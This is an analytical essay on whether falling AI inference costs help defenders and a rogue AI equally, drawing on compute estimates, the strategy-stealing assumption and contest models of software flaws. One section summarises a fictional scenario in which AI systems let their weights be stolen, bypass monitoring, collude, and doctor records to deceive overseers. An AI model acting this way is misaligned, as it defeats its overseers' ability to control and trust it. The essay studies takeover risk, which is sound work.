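# Whether Cheaper AI Inference Helps Defenders and Rogue AI Equally

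## Cheaper inference, rogue AI and the claim that the gains cancel out

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce an answer or a series of actions in response to a question or task. Training, which creates the model, is a separate, earlier expense. The price of inference has fallen very fast since companies began selling it in 2021, and this matters to an argument about how dangerous advanced AI could become.

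A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and operators and outside their effective control. In the worst case, it would take over and leave people with no say in their own future. Defenders are the people, institutions and AI systems that try to prevent, detect or stop a rogue AI's harmful actions.

A rogue AI has to run on somebody's computers and would probably have few of them, which is one reason to doubt that it could do much harm. Cheaper inference weakens this reason because the same computers can do more work. A common reply is that defenders get the same savings, so the balance between the two sides doesn't change.

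### What sets the number of copies

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) from memory, so the speed of reading from memory limits how fast the model can write. The chip also needs enough memory to hold the parameters and a record of everything each session has read and written so far. Large models run on several chips, which constantly exchange data. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026), of the AI trends research organisation Epoch AI, therefore compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by raw computing speed.

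One chip can serve several sessions at once, since a single fetch of the parameters can yield a token for each of them. Operators can choose many slow sessions or fewer fast ones. A "copy" of an AI is in practice one such session, which gives a simple product:

number of copies = number of chips × sessions per chip at the chosen speed

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the world could run by multiplying the number of AI chips by the number of sessions each chip can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind coding assistants. The paper estimates the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because AI chips need this fast memory and its supply limits their production. The estimate is tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable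 models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. Because agents work nights and weekends, 1.9 billion of them would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers.

A rogue AI's computing capacity looks small by comparison. Suppose the AI got hold of a thousand H200s, an older NVIDIA chip. In NVIDIA's own tests, an H200 ran 1.4 concurrent sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, the thousand chips would support about 1,400 copies, fewer than one for every million that Li and Bye's projected chips could run.

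The scarcity argument is that a rogue AI with few chips can run only a few copies of itself, too few to do the amount of work a takeover would require. The concentration of computing power in two countries lends this some support. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has been installed in the United States and about 10% in China, so their governments have jurisdiction over roughly four fifths of what a rogue AI might want to use. But the argument also depends on the number of sessions per chip staying low, and that number is rising.

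### How fast inference is getting cheaper

Inference efficiency is how much work of a given quality AI models can do with a fixed amount of hardware or money. Researchers measure efficiency per dollar by picking a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and tracking the lowest price at which any model reaches it.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls fastest just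 after a level of performance is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

Other estimates differ, mostly because they use different methods. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price per token was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. But newer reasoning models write many more tokens for each answer, so the total bill can be large even when the price per token is low. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the price of running a whole benchmark, using data from April 2024 to late 2025, and found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. About tenfold a year is a reasonable estimate for science and mathematics questions.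 The evidence is much weaker for software engineering, the tested skill closest to breaking into computers or securing them. The paper had only 21 price points for software engineering, and the margin of error is wide enough to include no fall at all.

All of these figures are for a fixed level of performance. The best model available at any moment has not become cheap to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running models on a benchmark stayed flat or rose over the same period, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that a shortage of chips will push up the price of frontier models, while smaller models quickly catch up with what the frontier can do today. So cheaper inference mostly makes it possible to run a great many copies of what was the best system a year earlier.

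The amount of hardware that exists matters as well as the price of using it. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs agents. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The growth in raw capacity is consistent with other estimates. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and an older Epoch AI estimate had total capacity growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

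### Which gains reach a rogue AI

Three different things lie behind these trends, and they do not all help the same people.

Better algorithms and smaller models let an existing chip do more. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate this gain by looking only at open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. Many sellers compete to offer these models, which leaves little profit margin in the price. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they estimated a gain of about threefold a year. In Epoch AI's price data, for example, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens, while Phi 4, a model small enough for a good consumer graphics card, scored 53% in December 2024 and cost 12 cents.

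Better chips are the next source of gain. In the same NVIDIA tests, the newer GB300 ran 57.5 sessions to the H200's 1.4, about 41 times as many. Per megawatt, it ran about 24 times as many. These are the vendor's numbers for one large model, which probably strains the H200's memory, and the gap would be narrower for a small model. The remaining source is more chips. Li's 4.6-fold growth combines better chips with more of them.

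Of the three, only better algorithms and smaller models improve inference on hardware that a rogue AI already holds. At a threefold gain each year, the 1,400 copies running on the thousand stolen H200s become 4,200 after one year and about 38,000 after three, all at the original level of quality. The world's other chips get the same threefold gain, and if Li's rate continued, new hardware would also increase their capacity 4.6-fold a year. After one year, the rogue AI would then have three times as many copies but only about a fifth of its former share of the world's total.

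Even the threefold figure may overstate the rogue AI's gain. Some efficiency techniques depend on number formats that only newer chips support. Much of the efficiency gain also comes from new, smaller models, which need not share the rogue AI's goals. To benefit, the rogue AI would have to compress itself into a smaller version or hand the work to a system it cannot fully trust, a problem its human opponents also face. But a rogue AI with money can rent chips or buy inference like any other customer. Better algorithms, better chips, more chips and competition between sellers then all lower the price it pays.

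### The symmetry argument

The reply to all this usually comes in a single sentence: good AI will protect us from bad AI. In that form it is hard to assess. Spelled out, the claim that cheaper inference leaves the balance unchanged needs four premises:

1. **Equal gain.** When inference gets cheaper, the rogue AI's capacity and the defenders' capacity grow by the same factor.
2. **Relative capacity.** The outcome depends only on the ratio between the two capacities, and not on how large either of them is.
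3. **Equal conversion.** Defenders turn added capacity into working defence as fast as the rogue AI turns it into attack.
4. **Loyalty.** The defenders' extra AI copies are in fact on the defenders' side.
5. **Conclusion.** Therefore cheaper inference does not change the rogue AI's chances.

Let R be the rogue AI's capacity and D the defenders' capacity. If cheaper inference multiplies both by g, their ratio becomes gR/gD, which equals R/D. If the rogue AI's chance of success depends only on that ratio, then the gain doesn't change it, however large g is.

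The symmetry argument depends mostly on the premise that **relative capacity** is what matters. The scarcity argument was that 1,400 copies are too few, so moving to a claim about the ratio between the two sides changes the subject, perhaps with good reason. Suppose defenders run 1.4 million copies against the rogue AI's 1,400, and inference becomes ten times cheaper. The ratio is still a thousand to one, but the rogue AI can now run 14,000 copies, enough for an attack that takes 10,000 working together. The defenders also have ten times as many copies to catch it with, and whether that is enough depends on the details of the attack. The premise can also fail in the defenders' favor, since they may at some point have enough copies to check everything worth attacking, after which extra attackers gain very little.

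**Equal gain** is already doubtful because the hardware figures suggest that defenders gain more than a rogue AI that cannot get new chips. Two things reduce that advantage. Defenders are partly people and institutions, and cheaper inference does not multiply people. Most of the new hardware will also be used for writing code and answering customers' questions, so D includes only the capacity assigned to security, not the world's total.

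Equal conversion is doubtful because attack and defence are different jobs. An intruder needs only one weakness and can use it the day they find it. A defender who finds the same weakness has to repair every machine that has it, many of which belong to other people, and has to do so legally.

The **loyalty** premise is the easiest to overlook because it sounds like a definition. Yet the defenders' AI systems may come from the same developers and training methods as the rogue AI, or may even be the same model. If 1% of the defenders' 1.4 million copies sided with the rogue AI, it would gain 14,000 copies, ten times what it can run on its own chips, and the ratio of loyal to rogue copies would fall by a factor of about eleven. g still cancels as long as the 1% stays fixed, but it may not stay fixed. If cheap inference leads defenders to replace human staff with AI, more of the defence would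 depend on systems whose loyalty nobody has established.

Eight cases bear on these premises. Two concern relative capacity. The first is a thought experiment about a world where rogue AI holds 1 percent of resources, which depends on the strategy-stealing assumption (roughly, that whatever a rogue AI can do with its share, everyone else can imitate with theirs). The second is a model of software flaws that uses a contest success function, a formula giving the attacker's expected success from what each side invests. A model of who reaches a new capability first as computing gets cheaper and the case of a rogue population running on rented or stolen chips both test equal gain. Three cases test equal conversion: trials that compare attack and investigation at the same cost; Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early use of a strong model to find software flaws; and the defence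 against engineered pathogens, which needs factory-made protective equipment. The last case tests loyalty, using AI monitoring of AI agents and a real intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

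## A world where rogue AI holds 1 percent of resources

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world in which humans control 99% of all resources and unaligned AI controls the other 1%. Such AI is effectively rogue, because it uses its own resources for goals that people don't share. Christiano asked whether humans could then expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to go, in the long run, to things they like. His answer was a qualified yes, because 99 groups of people, each with 1% of resources, could each do whatever the AI does with its share.

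### Ninety-nine groups against one

The core of the argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed prize. Each player chooses an action, and these choices, together with some unknown fact about the world, determine the players' shares, which are never negative and add up to one. The game is symmetric if the shares don't depend on who the players are, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares.

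Taylor proved that if a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows how the others choose their actions, it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact is. In Christiano's world, k is 100. The human majority splits into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's. Every group chooses its actions by the AI's method, including any randomness in it, and independently of the other groups. The rules treat all 100 groups alike, so each has the same expected share of the prize. The AI's expected share is therefore at most 1%, and people get the rest.

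A majority can sometimes get much more than its proportional share. Taylor describes a game in which the prize goes to whoever picks the most popular of many actions. A majority can choose an action at random and all play it, while outsiders can only guess which one it chose. But a majority is not guaranteed more than a proportional share in general, and one reader of Taylor's post pointed out games in which a coalition of nearly two thirds cannot get more than half.

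The proof needs a fixed prize, interchangeable players and knowledge of the opponent's method. Taylor was most worried about the last. The best way to gain resources depends on where you are and what you already have, so copying somebody's exact moves is usually pointless. A group instead has to copy how its opponent turns circumstances into a plan, and Taylor conceded that it isn't obvious how to infer that from another agent's behaviour.

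Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence over the distant future, an equally large group of humans can do something comparable and gain about as much. The influence has to be "flexible", meaning people can decide later how to use it, since they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The word "stealing" comes from game theory and here means using the same kind of strategy, not spying. For example, if an unaligned AI gets rich by trading, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and earn the money for humans.

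### From resources to inference

Christiano was writing about resources in general, such as money, land, computers, and political influence. He did not discuss the price of inference, but his argument seems easy to extend to it. If the rogue AI has 1 unit of inference capacity and humans have 99, making inference ten times cheaper raises those figures to 10 and 990. The rogue AI still has 1%, people can still form 99 groups of its size, and Taylor's proof does not depend on the size of a unit.

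However, the proof applies only to the AI's expected share. An expected share of 1% could mean that the AI is certain to end up with 1% of the future, or that it has a 1% chance of ending up with all of it. The difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about a takeover, but the symmetry argument doesn't establish which is true.

One percent is also a large number of agents. It would be 19 million of the 1.9 billion in Li and Bye's estimate, compared with 1,400 copies on the thousand stolen H200s. The scarcity argument therefore doesn't apply to Christiano's starting point, because his rogue AI already has plenty of copies. If people are safe there, it is only because they have 99 times as many. But in the simple models of *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, equal growth on both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

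### Where copying breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Some, such as the drift of human values between generations, have little to do with computing. Cheaper inference directly affects others, but not all in the same way.

Christiano considers the most important failure to be that people may learn to build smart AI without learning to align it. If every smart AI ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. Humans would then have no real control over much of their nominal 99%. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented under the post that he found it hard to see how the world would reach a 99-to-1 split. He worried about cases where alignment fails and people deploy the AI anyway, and there he would expect unaligned AI to hold most of the resources.

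Cheaper inference makes this failure worse even if the unreliable fraction of AI systems never changes. Suppose that of the defenders' 99 units, 49 are human work and 50 are AI work, and that a tenth of the AI work comes from systems that would side with the rogue AI in a conflict. The rogue side then has 1 + 5 = 6 units out of 100. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, human work stays at 49 units, while the defenders' AI work grows to 500 and the rogue AI's to 10. With a tenth of the 500 defecting, the rogue side has 60 units out of 559, or nearly 11%. The numbers are invented, but the rogue side's share would rise with other numbers too, because human work becomes a smaller part of the defence. The extra AI copies meant to restore the balance may themselves be misaligned.

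*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a fictional scenario written with the AI Futures Project, explores this possibility. Several companies have AI systems of similar strength. One system, Agent-4, secretly opposes its developer but also does much of its cybersecurity, so when Chinese hackers next try to steal its parameters, it lets them. The Chinese company gives the stolen copy to its own AI, Deep-1, with instructions to be careful. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, bypasses the company's monitoring and talks to Agent-4, and the two merge into a single organisation of several hundred thousand instances. Later, the US government has Agent-4 and a rival company's AI examine each other for misalignment. The rival correctly judges Agent-4 to be misaligned, but Agent-4 has doctored its own records, and the human scientists can't tell which AI to believe. The scenario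 isn't evidence that such things will happen, but it shows why we can't count every AI system except the known rogue as part of the defence.

Large numbers of AI systems could also make disloyalty harder to notice. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a world that people find hard to understand because so many fast, expert AI systems are at work in it. At present, whoever deploys an AI system usually has to understand the job it will do, but he expects that work to be automated too.

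**Human fragility** is another failure that cheaper inference makes worse. People need air, food and freedom from plague, and an AI that cares only about paperclips doesn't. It can threaten to release an engineered pathogen, and its opponents can't usefully make the same threat in return. Christiano notes that machines are vulnerable too, since they rely on complicated infrastructure. But a tenfold gain in inference lets a rogue AI do ten times as much work on finding ways to hurt people, without making people's bodies any less vulnerable. Defenders can also do ten times as much research, but to protect people against pathogens they need physical goods that inference can't supply. Persuasion creates a similar problem. If aligned AI does whatever a certain person wants, an opponent can attack it by changing that person's mind. A rogue AI with more copies can hold more conversations, while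 the person has no more hours in the day. People could protect themselves by not talking to strangers, but most would hate living that way.

**Threats** work differently. Suppose that 99% of agents want X and 1% want Y, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority cannot copy this strategy, because they would lose nearly everything they have by carrying out the threat. In the discussion under the post, Lukas Finnveden traced the problem to Taylor's assumption of a fixed prize. Her theorem covers games in which players compete for shares of the prize, not games in which a player can destroy it. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this problem is but could imagine it being very serious. Cheaper inference matters here mainly if it gives the minority enough capacity to make the threat credible. If that takes 5 units, a rogue AI that grows from 1 unit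 to 10 becomes able to make the threat, even if its share stays at 1%. Once it is well past that point, further gains change little.

**Recklessness** gives a rogue AI roughly the same advantage as inference gets cheaper. An AI that doesn't mind a small chance of wrecking the world can use productive but dangerous methods that cautious people avoid. This willingness comes from the AI's goals, which cheaper inference doesn't change. Christiano thought this was a minor problem because destroying the world on purpose is easier than doing so by accident. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote many of the comments on the post, replied that some people do want to destroy the world, for instance to end all suffering, and could build AI that shares their goal. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

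It is less clear which side **coordination** favors. Unaligned AI systems may have goals that are easy to write down, which would make it easy for them to reach an agreement and act together. People with 99% of the resources might not manage to form even one coalition as efficient as the AI's, let alone 99. Christiano thinks people have decent remedies. They can divide the proceeds of joint projects fairly, let members vote to block certain uses of shared resources, or hold lotteries that concentrate influence in a few hands. These work best among people who trust each other. Cheaper inference probably widens the gap, because ten times as many copies of one model still share one set of goals, while ten times as much activity across thousands of firms and governments gives them more to agree on. But AI assistants might help people negotiate, and I know of no measurement that settles the question.

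### How much of the 99 percent takes part

The last failure on Christiano's list is that people care about many things besides the long-run future, while a single-minded AI may not. If the AI devotes its 1 unit of resources to the contest over the long-run future and people devote a tenth of their 99, the AI contributes 1 of the 10.9 units used. That is about 9% of the effort, from 1% of the resources.

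Cheaper inference leaves this figure unchanged only if people keep devoting a tenth of their capacity to the contest, and they may not.

| | Rogue AI's units | Defenders' units in the contest | Rogue AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders commit everything | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Defenders commit a tenth | 1 | 9.9 | 9% |
| Tenfold gain, defenders still commit a tenth | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| Tenfold gain, defenders do no more than before | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
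| Tenfold gain, defenders commit a fifth | 10 | 198 | 5% |

The fourth row is the most worrying. If all the new capacity goes to customers, the rogue AI catches up with the defence even though its share of the world's resources hasn't grown. The fifth row shows that the defence could just as well extend its lead, with relatively little sacrifice. With 990 units, people could double the fraction they commit to defence and still have eight times as much left for everything else as they had in total before the gain.

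Christiano treats the AI's greater focus as a one-time advantage that a majority might even reverse, for example by taxing those who save everything for later. Wei Dai thought this dismissed the problem too easily. If people would wish, after careful thought, that they had cared more about the long term, then even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the future's potential value. This objection is stronger in a conflict over control, because the losers may not be able to tax anyone.

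### Copying the AI or stopping it

Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough for people to act as if it were and then study how it can fail. In a poll attached to his post, 23 readers gave their probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation for this purpose. The median was 28%, and only four readers went above 50%. The respondents were volunteers on a specialist forum, so the poll shows little more than that people who know the idea well disagree about it.

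His other conclusion, that a majority can stop a minority without having to copy it, seems to me more useful for defence. People who control 99% of resources can pass laws, cut off power and seize computers without being as good as the AI at whatever it is doing. Here the ratio does favour the defenders, and cheaper inference gives them more capacity to search for the rogue AI. But they have to know that it exists and roughly where it is, and a rogue population on rented or stolen chips would do its best to hide both. They also have to agree to act while it is still easy to do so.

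Wei Dai's main objections concern whether people could copy the AI's strategy even in principle. The AI might follow a long-term plan too subtle for humans to notice or understand. Christiano answered that nobody needs to observe the plan, because an aligned AI can run the same kind of search and find an equally good plan by itself. Dai replied that the unaligned AI plans directly for its goal, while the aligned AI in Christiano's proposals serves its user's short-term wishes and stays under the user's control, so it inherits the user's mistakes. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program, where knowing that your opponent is taking the better squares doesn't help you. The only remedy is to let your own program, which aims only to win, choose every move.

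Christiano responded that a user's wishes can be broad. A user can ask the AI to gain whatever influence will be useful later and to make sure they remain in charge of it, rather than asking for something as specific as starting a car company. If the user thinks other agents are collecting more valuable resources, an AI that serves the user well will collect those too. Dai was not persuaded that the AI could do this and still leave the human meaningfully in control, and the exchange ended there.

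Cheaper inference strengthens Dai's objection. Defenders can run more AI, and run it faster, but the person who approves its decisions doesn't speed up. If that person keeps checking them, defenders will eventually turn their added capacity into results more slowly than the rogue AI does. If the person stops checking, the defence depends on the loyalty of AI systems that nobody is supervising. Christiano's reply holds only if alignment works, which he would readily admit, since he put alignment first on his list.

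### The historical record

Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that big shifts in this balance are rare. The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a given degree of success. Since the 1970s the cost of computation has fallen about ten-million-fold for attackers and defenders alike, yet lone hackers have not brought down whole economies and no country has gained a decisive lead. Viruses and ransomware remain a nuisance that threatens only a small part of the internet's value. Tabarrok adds that war deaths per capita show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, and that a millionfold fall in the cost of sequencing a human genome brought no visible rise in biological attacks.

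His tentative explanation is that attackers and defenders are mostly the same people. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker has to protect their own computers, so a technology that helps one activity more than the other may not favour anyone in particular. In a follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, he adds an economic mechanism, which is that the targets of a new weapon can afford to spend more on neutralising it when it endangers more of value. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, for example, its owner would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the ship.

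Readers raised several objections to the evidence. The graph of war deaths has a logarithmic scale, so changes of a hundredfold or more look small. In replies to Tabarrok's essay, several people doubted that deaths measure the balance between offence and defence at all, since the First World War favoured defenders and was one of the deadliest on the graph. The modest harm from hacking doesn't show that the balance stayed the same either. In the Second World War, teams of brilliant people could break an enemy's ciphers, but today anyone can download encryption that no government can break. People moved their banking and shopping online because of this enormous shift towards defence. Without it, they would have kept their valuables off the internet, and the losses would have looked just as small.

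Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, raised an objection that I think is decisive for the case of takeover. Even if the balance is stable on average over the long run, a society can lose everything during a temporary swing, as many have. A rogue AI would need an advantage only for long enough to make its control permanent. In Tabarrok's stabilising mechanism, a state that invents a terrible weapon must expect its rivals to copy it, so it looks for a defence. O'Keefe questioned whether this carries over to AI, because an AI that no longer needed human labour could make the air unbreathable without much danger to itself. A rogue AI would still have to defend its chips and power supply from people trying to switch them off.

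O'Keefe also noted that the worst wars have become deadlier. The graph shows no conflicts before 1600 that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several per century after that. One reader offered the less alarming explanation that twentieth-century wars involved much of the world at once, whereas the English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but barely affected the worldwide death rate.

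Anyone who predicts that cheaper inference will upset everything still has to explain why Tabarrok's history doesn't apply, since people made the same prediction about cheaper computing and were wrong. The comparison is weakest on speed. The price of computing fell ten-million-fold over about fifty years, or roughly 1.4-fold a year, while the price of inference on science and mathematics questions has recently fallen tenfold a year. The slower decline gave defenders decades to invent modern encryption, build a security industry and learn from their mistakes.

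### The same ratio at a faster pace

Critics in 2026 accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI might make attackers and defenders better by the same factor, but argued that the world would still change because everything would happen faster and each mistake would do more damage. A stolen password or an overlooked flaw is more harmful when the intruder can exploit it within minutes and combine it with ten others.

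Some parts of defence take a fixed amount of time, and that alone can reverse an outcome. Suppose a rogue AI takes 20 days to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Defenders take 10 days to find the same flaw and 7 more to get the repair approved and installed, so they finish three days early. If both sides' AI works ten times faster, the attack is ready in 2 days. Defenders find the flaw in 1 day but still need 7 for the repair, so they finish six days late.

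The number of attempts matters too. Suppose each takeover attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, and this chance depends only on the ratio between the two sides' resources. A rogue AI that can make 100 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If cheaper inference lets it make 1,000, the chance rises to about 63%, even though the odds of each attempt haven't changed. Real attempts aren't independent, since a failed one alerts defenders and may get the AI shut down. But the harder a successful takeover would be to reverse, the less it helps defenders to stop almost every attempt.

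The gains may not reach all defenders, either. A large AI developer can run its best model on its own security around the clock, while a hospital, a small company or the volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software may have neither the tools nor the staff to act on their findings. An attacker can pick the weakest of them. Lahav, in *The End-State Fallacy*, accepts that AI may eventually check every line of code and repair flaws before anyone can exploit them, but argues that attack is currently growing faster than defence. He runs a security company, Irregular, so he has an interest in people believing this. His distinction between the eventual balance and the current one holds regardless. Even if defenders end up with the advantage, they could lack it for several years first, and one of those years would be enough for a takeover.

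## A model of software flaws in which equal gains do not cancel

Economists study wars, lawsuits, lobbying and similar situations using contest success functions, which turn what each side invests into the attacker's expected success. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) describes these as situations in which the two sides' costly efforts work against each other instead of combining to produce something. The claim that only relative capacity matters is about the shape of such a function.

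### Ratios and differences

Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and F(A, D) the attacker's expected success. The symmetry argument is exact only if F(gA, gD) = F(A, D) for every gain g. Setting g = 1/D then gives F(A, D) = F(A/D, 1), so success depends only on the ratio of the investments. Conversely, the argument is exact for any formula that depends only on this ratio, because g cancels.

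The most common formula in the economics of conflict is of this kind. In the ratio form, the attacker's chance of winning is

A^m / (A^m + D^m)

where m sets how strongly extra effort pays off. If m is 1, A is 10 and D is 100, the attacker's chance is 10/110, or about 9%. It is still 9% if both sides invest ten times as much. Giving one side a built-in advantage doesn't change this. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a version that weights the two efforts differently, since a defender can often do more with the same weapons. With weights of 0.2 for the attacker and 0.8 for the defender, the attacker's chance drops to about 2% and then stays there however much both sides grow. So it is no objection to the symmetry argument that attack is easier than defence, or harder.

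Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts:

1 / (1 + e^(k(D − A)))

With k = 0.02 and the same investments, the attacker's chance is 14%. It falls to under 3% when both sides double their investment and to about 1 in 8,000 when both invest five times as much. Adding 100 units to each side would not change the attacker's chance, but multiplying both investments by the same factor widens the gap between them, which helps the side that already invests more. Cheaper inference multiplies both sides' effective investment, so in such a contest it would favour defenders as long as they started with more.

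Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form to fit conflicts with hiding places, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted. A hunt for a rogue AI seems closer to the conditions for the difference form. But the difference form gives a side that invests nothing some success, 12% in this example. That makes sense for a country that surrenders and keeps part of its wealth, but much less sense for an intruder who never tries to break in.

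A third form allows for a draw. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, add a constant s to the denominator, which gives A / (s + A + D) in the simplest case. The constant acts as the fixed effort of a third player, Nature, who wins when neither side does. If s is 100, our attacker's chance is just under 5%, and a tenfold gain for both sides raises it to over 8%. This is close to the scarcity argument in mathematical form. The sheer size of the job may be part of what stops a rogue AI with few copies from taking over, and the job doesn't grow when inference gets cheaper.

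Economists haven't settled which form is right. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these formulas in 2006, and they suspected that the ratio form is popular largely because it is easy to work with. It is better to derive the formula from how a particular kind of attack works.

### Two searches for the same flaws

Ben Garfinkel (not the economist quoted above) and Allan Dafoe did this for software in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*. They wanted to know how many zero-days an attacker can collect. A zero-day is a software flaw that the attacker knows about but the defender doesn't. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows.

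Suppose that a defender's software contains N flaws. The attacker and the defender both search for them, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until there are none left. The two searches are independent, so a flaw that the attacker finds is no more or less likely than any other to be one that the defender finds. Nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime, and a flaw that the defender has found is of no use to the attacker. The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, the smaller of N and A, and the defender misses a fraction (N − min(N, D)) / N of them. Multiplying the two gives

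expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 1,000 flaws, an attacker who can find 10 and a defender who can find 100, equal gains have the following effect:

| Gain on both sides | Attacker finds | Defender finds | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 9 |
| Twofold | 20 | 200 | 16 |
| Fivefold | 50 | 500 | 25 |
| Ninefold | 90 | 900 | 9 |
| Tenfold | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |

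The defender has ten times the attacker's effort in every row, yet the number of zero-days nearly triples and then falls to nothing.

At first, both sides have found so few flaws that they rarely find the same one. Doubling both searches at this stage gives the attacker almost twice as many flaws that the defender has missed. As the defender's list grows, more of the attacker's finds are already on it. Eventually the defender reaches saturation, having found and dealt with every flaw, and no amount of further searching helps the attacker.

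Relative capacity still sets the height of the peak in this model. If the attacker had a fifth of the defender's effort instead of a tenth, the peak would be 50 zero-days rather than 25. But for any attacker weaker than the defender, the peak comes when the defender has found half the flaws, and whether the defender has reached that point depends on its absolute capacity.

The defender's eventual safety also comes late. When the defender has found 990 of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker can still expect about one zero-day. When the defender has found 100 flaws, an attacker needs only a ninetieth of the defender's effort to expect one, and when the defender has found 500, it needs only a 250th. Until defenders had found nearly every flaw, their numbers would do little to stop a rogue AI that needs a single way into a data centre.

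The length of the bad period depends on the rate of progress and the starting point. If both sides' capacity grew tenfold a year, the attacker in the table would be better off than at the start for about eleven months. That is about as fast as the price of answering science and mathematics questions has been falling. At threefold a year, the estimate for better algorithms alone, the attacker would be better off for two years. A defender who began by finding one flaw in a thousand, rather than one in ten, would need more than six years at the threefold rate to find them all.

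Some of the older military literature defines the offense-defense balance in a way that makes equal gains cancel. One standard account treats the balance as a single fixed ratio. If $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, the balance is 3:1, and $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of two armies that both double in size before an invasion, where "it is not safe to assume that the effect will simply cancel out". Extra soldiers first help the invader pour through poorly guarded stretches of the border, but with enough soldiers on both sides, no such stretches remain.

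### When to expect a rise and then a fall

The two models have the same structure, and *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* gives four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern:

1. An attack on a fully defended point achieves almost nothing.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
3. At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one point where the defence is thin enough to exploit.
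4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something that matters if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the requirement that the defender can cover everything. Suppose a warship fires three interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. One missile in eight gets through. If the enemy fires 8 missiles, the ship can expect one hit. If both sides fire ten times as many, it can expect ten. The ratio of interceptors to missiles determines the percentage that get through, but whether the ship sinks depends on the number. Adding interceptors won't eventually block every missile, because they would get in each other's way.

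Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing (tricking people into giving access) for later work. It may be more like missile defence than like the search for software flaws. If a filter stops 99% of fraudulent messages, an attacker who sends ten times as many still gets ten times as many through, and the defender has no finite list of possible messages to exhaust. Defenders can reasonably hope for saturation where the attack surface (all the points at which someone can attack a system) is finite and they can work through those points and close them.

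### Similar searchers and new software

Assuming that the two searches are independent probably overstates the attacker's strength. Automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more overlap favours the defender. In the extreme case, where the defender finds everything the attacker finds, there are no zero-days at any level of investment.

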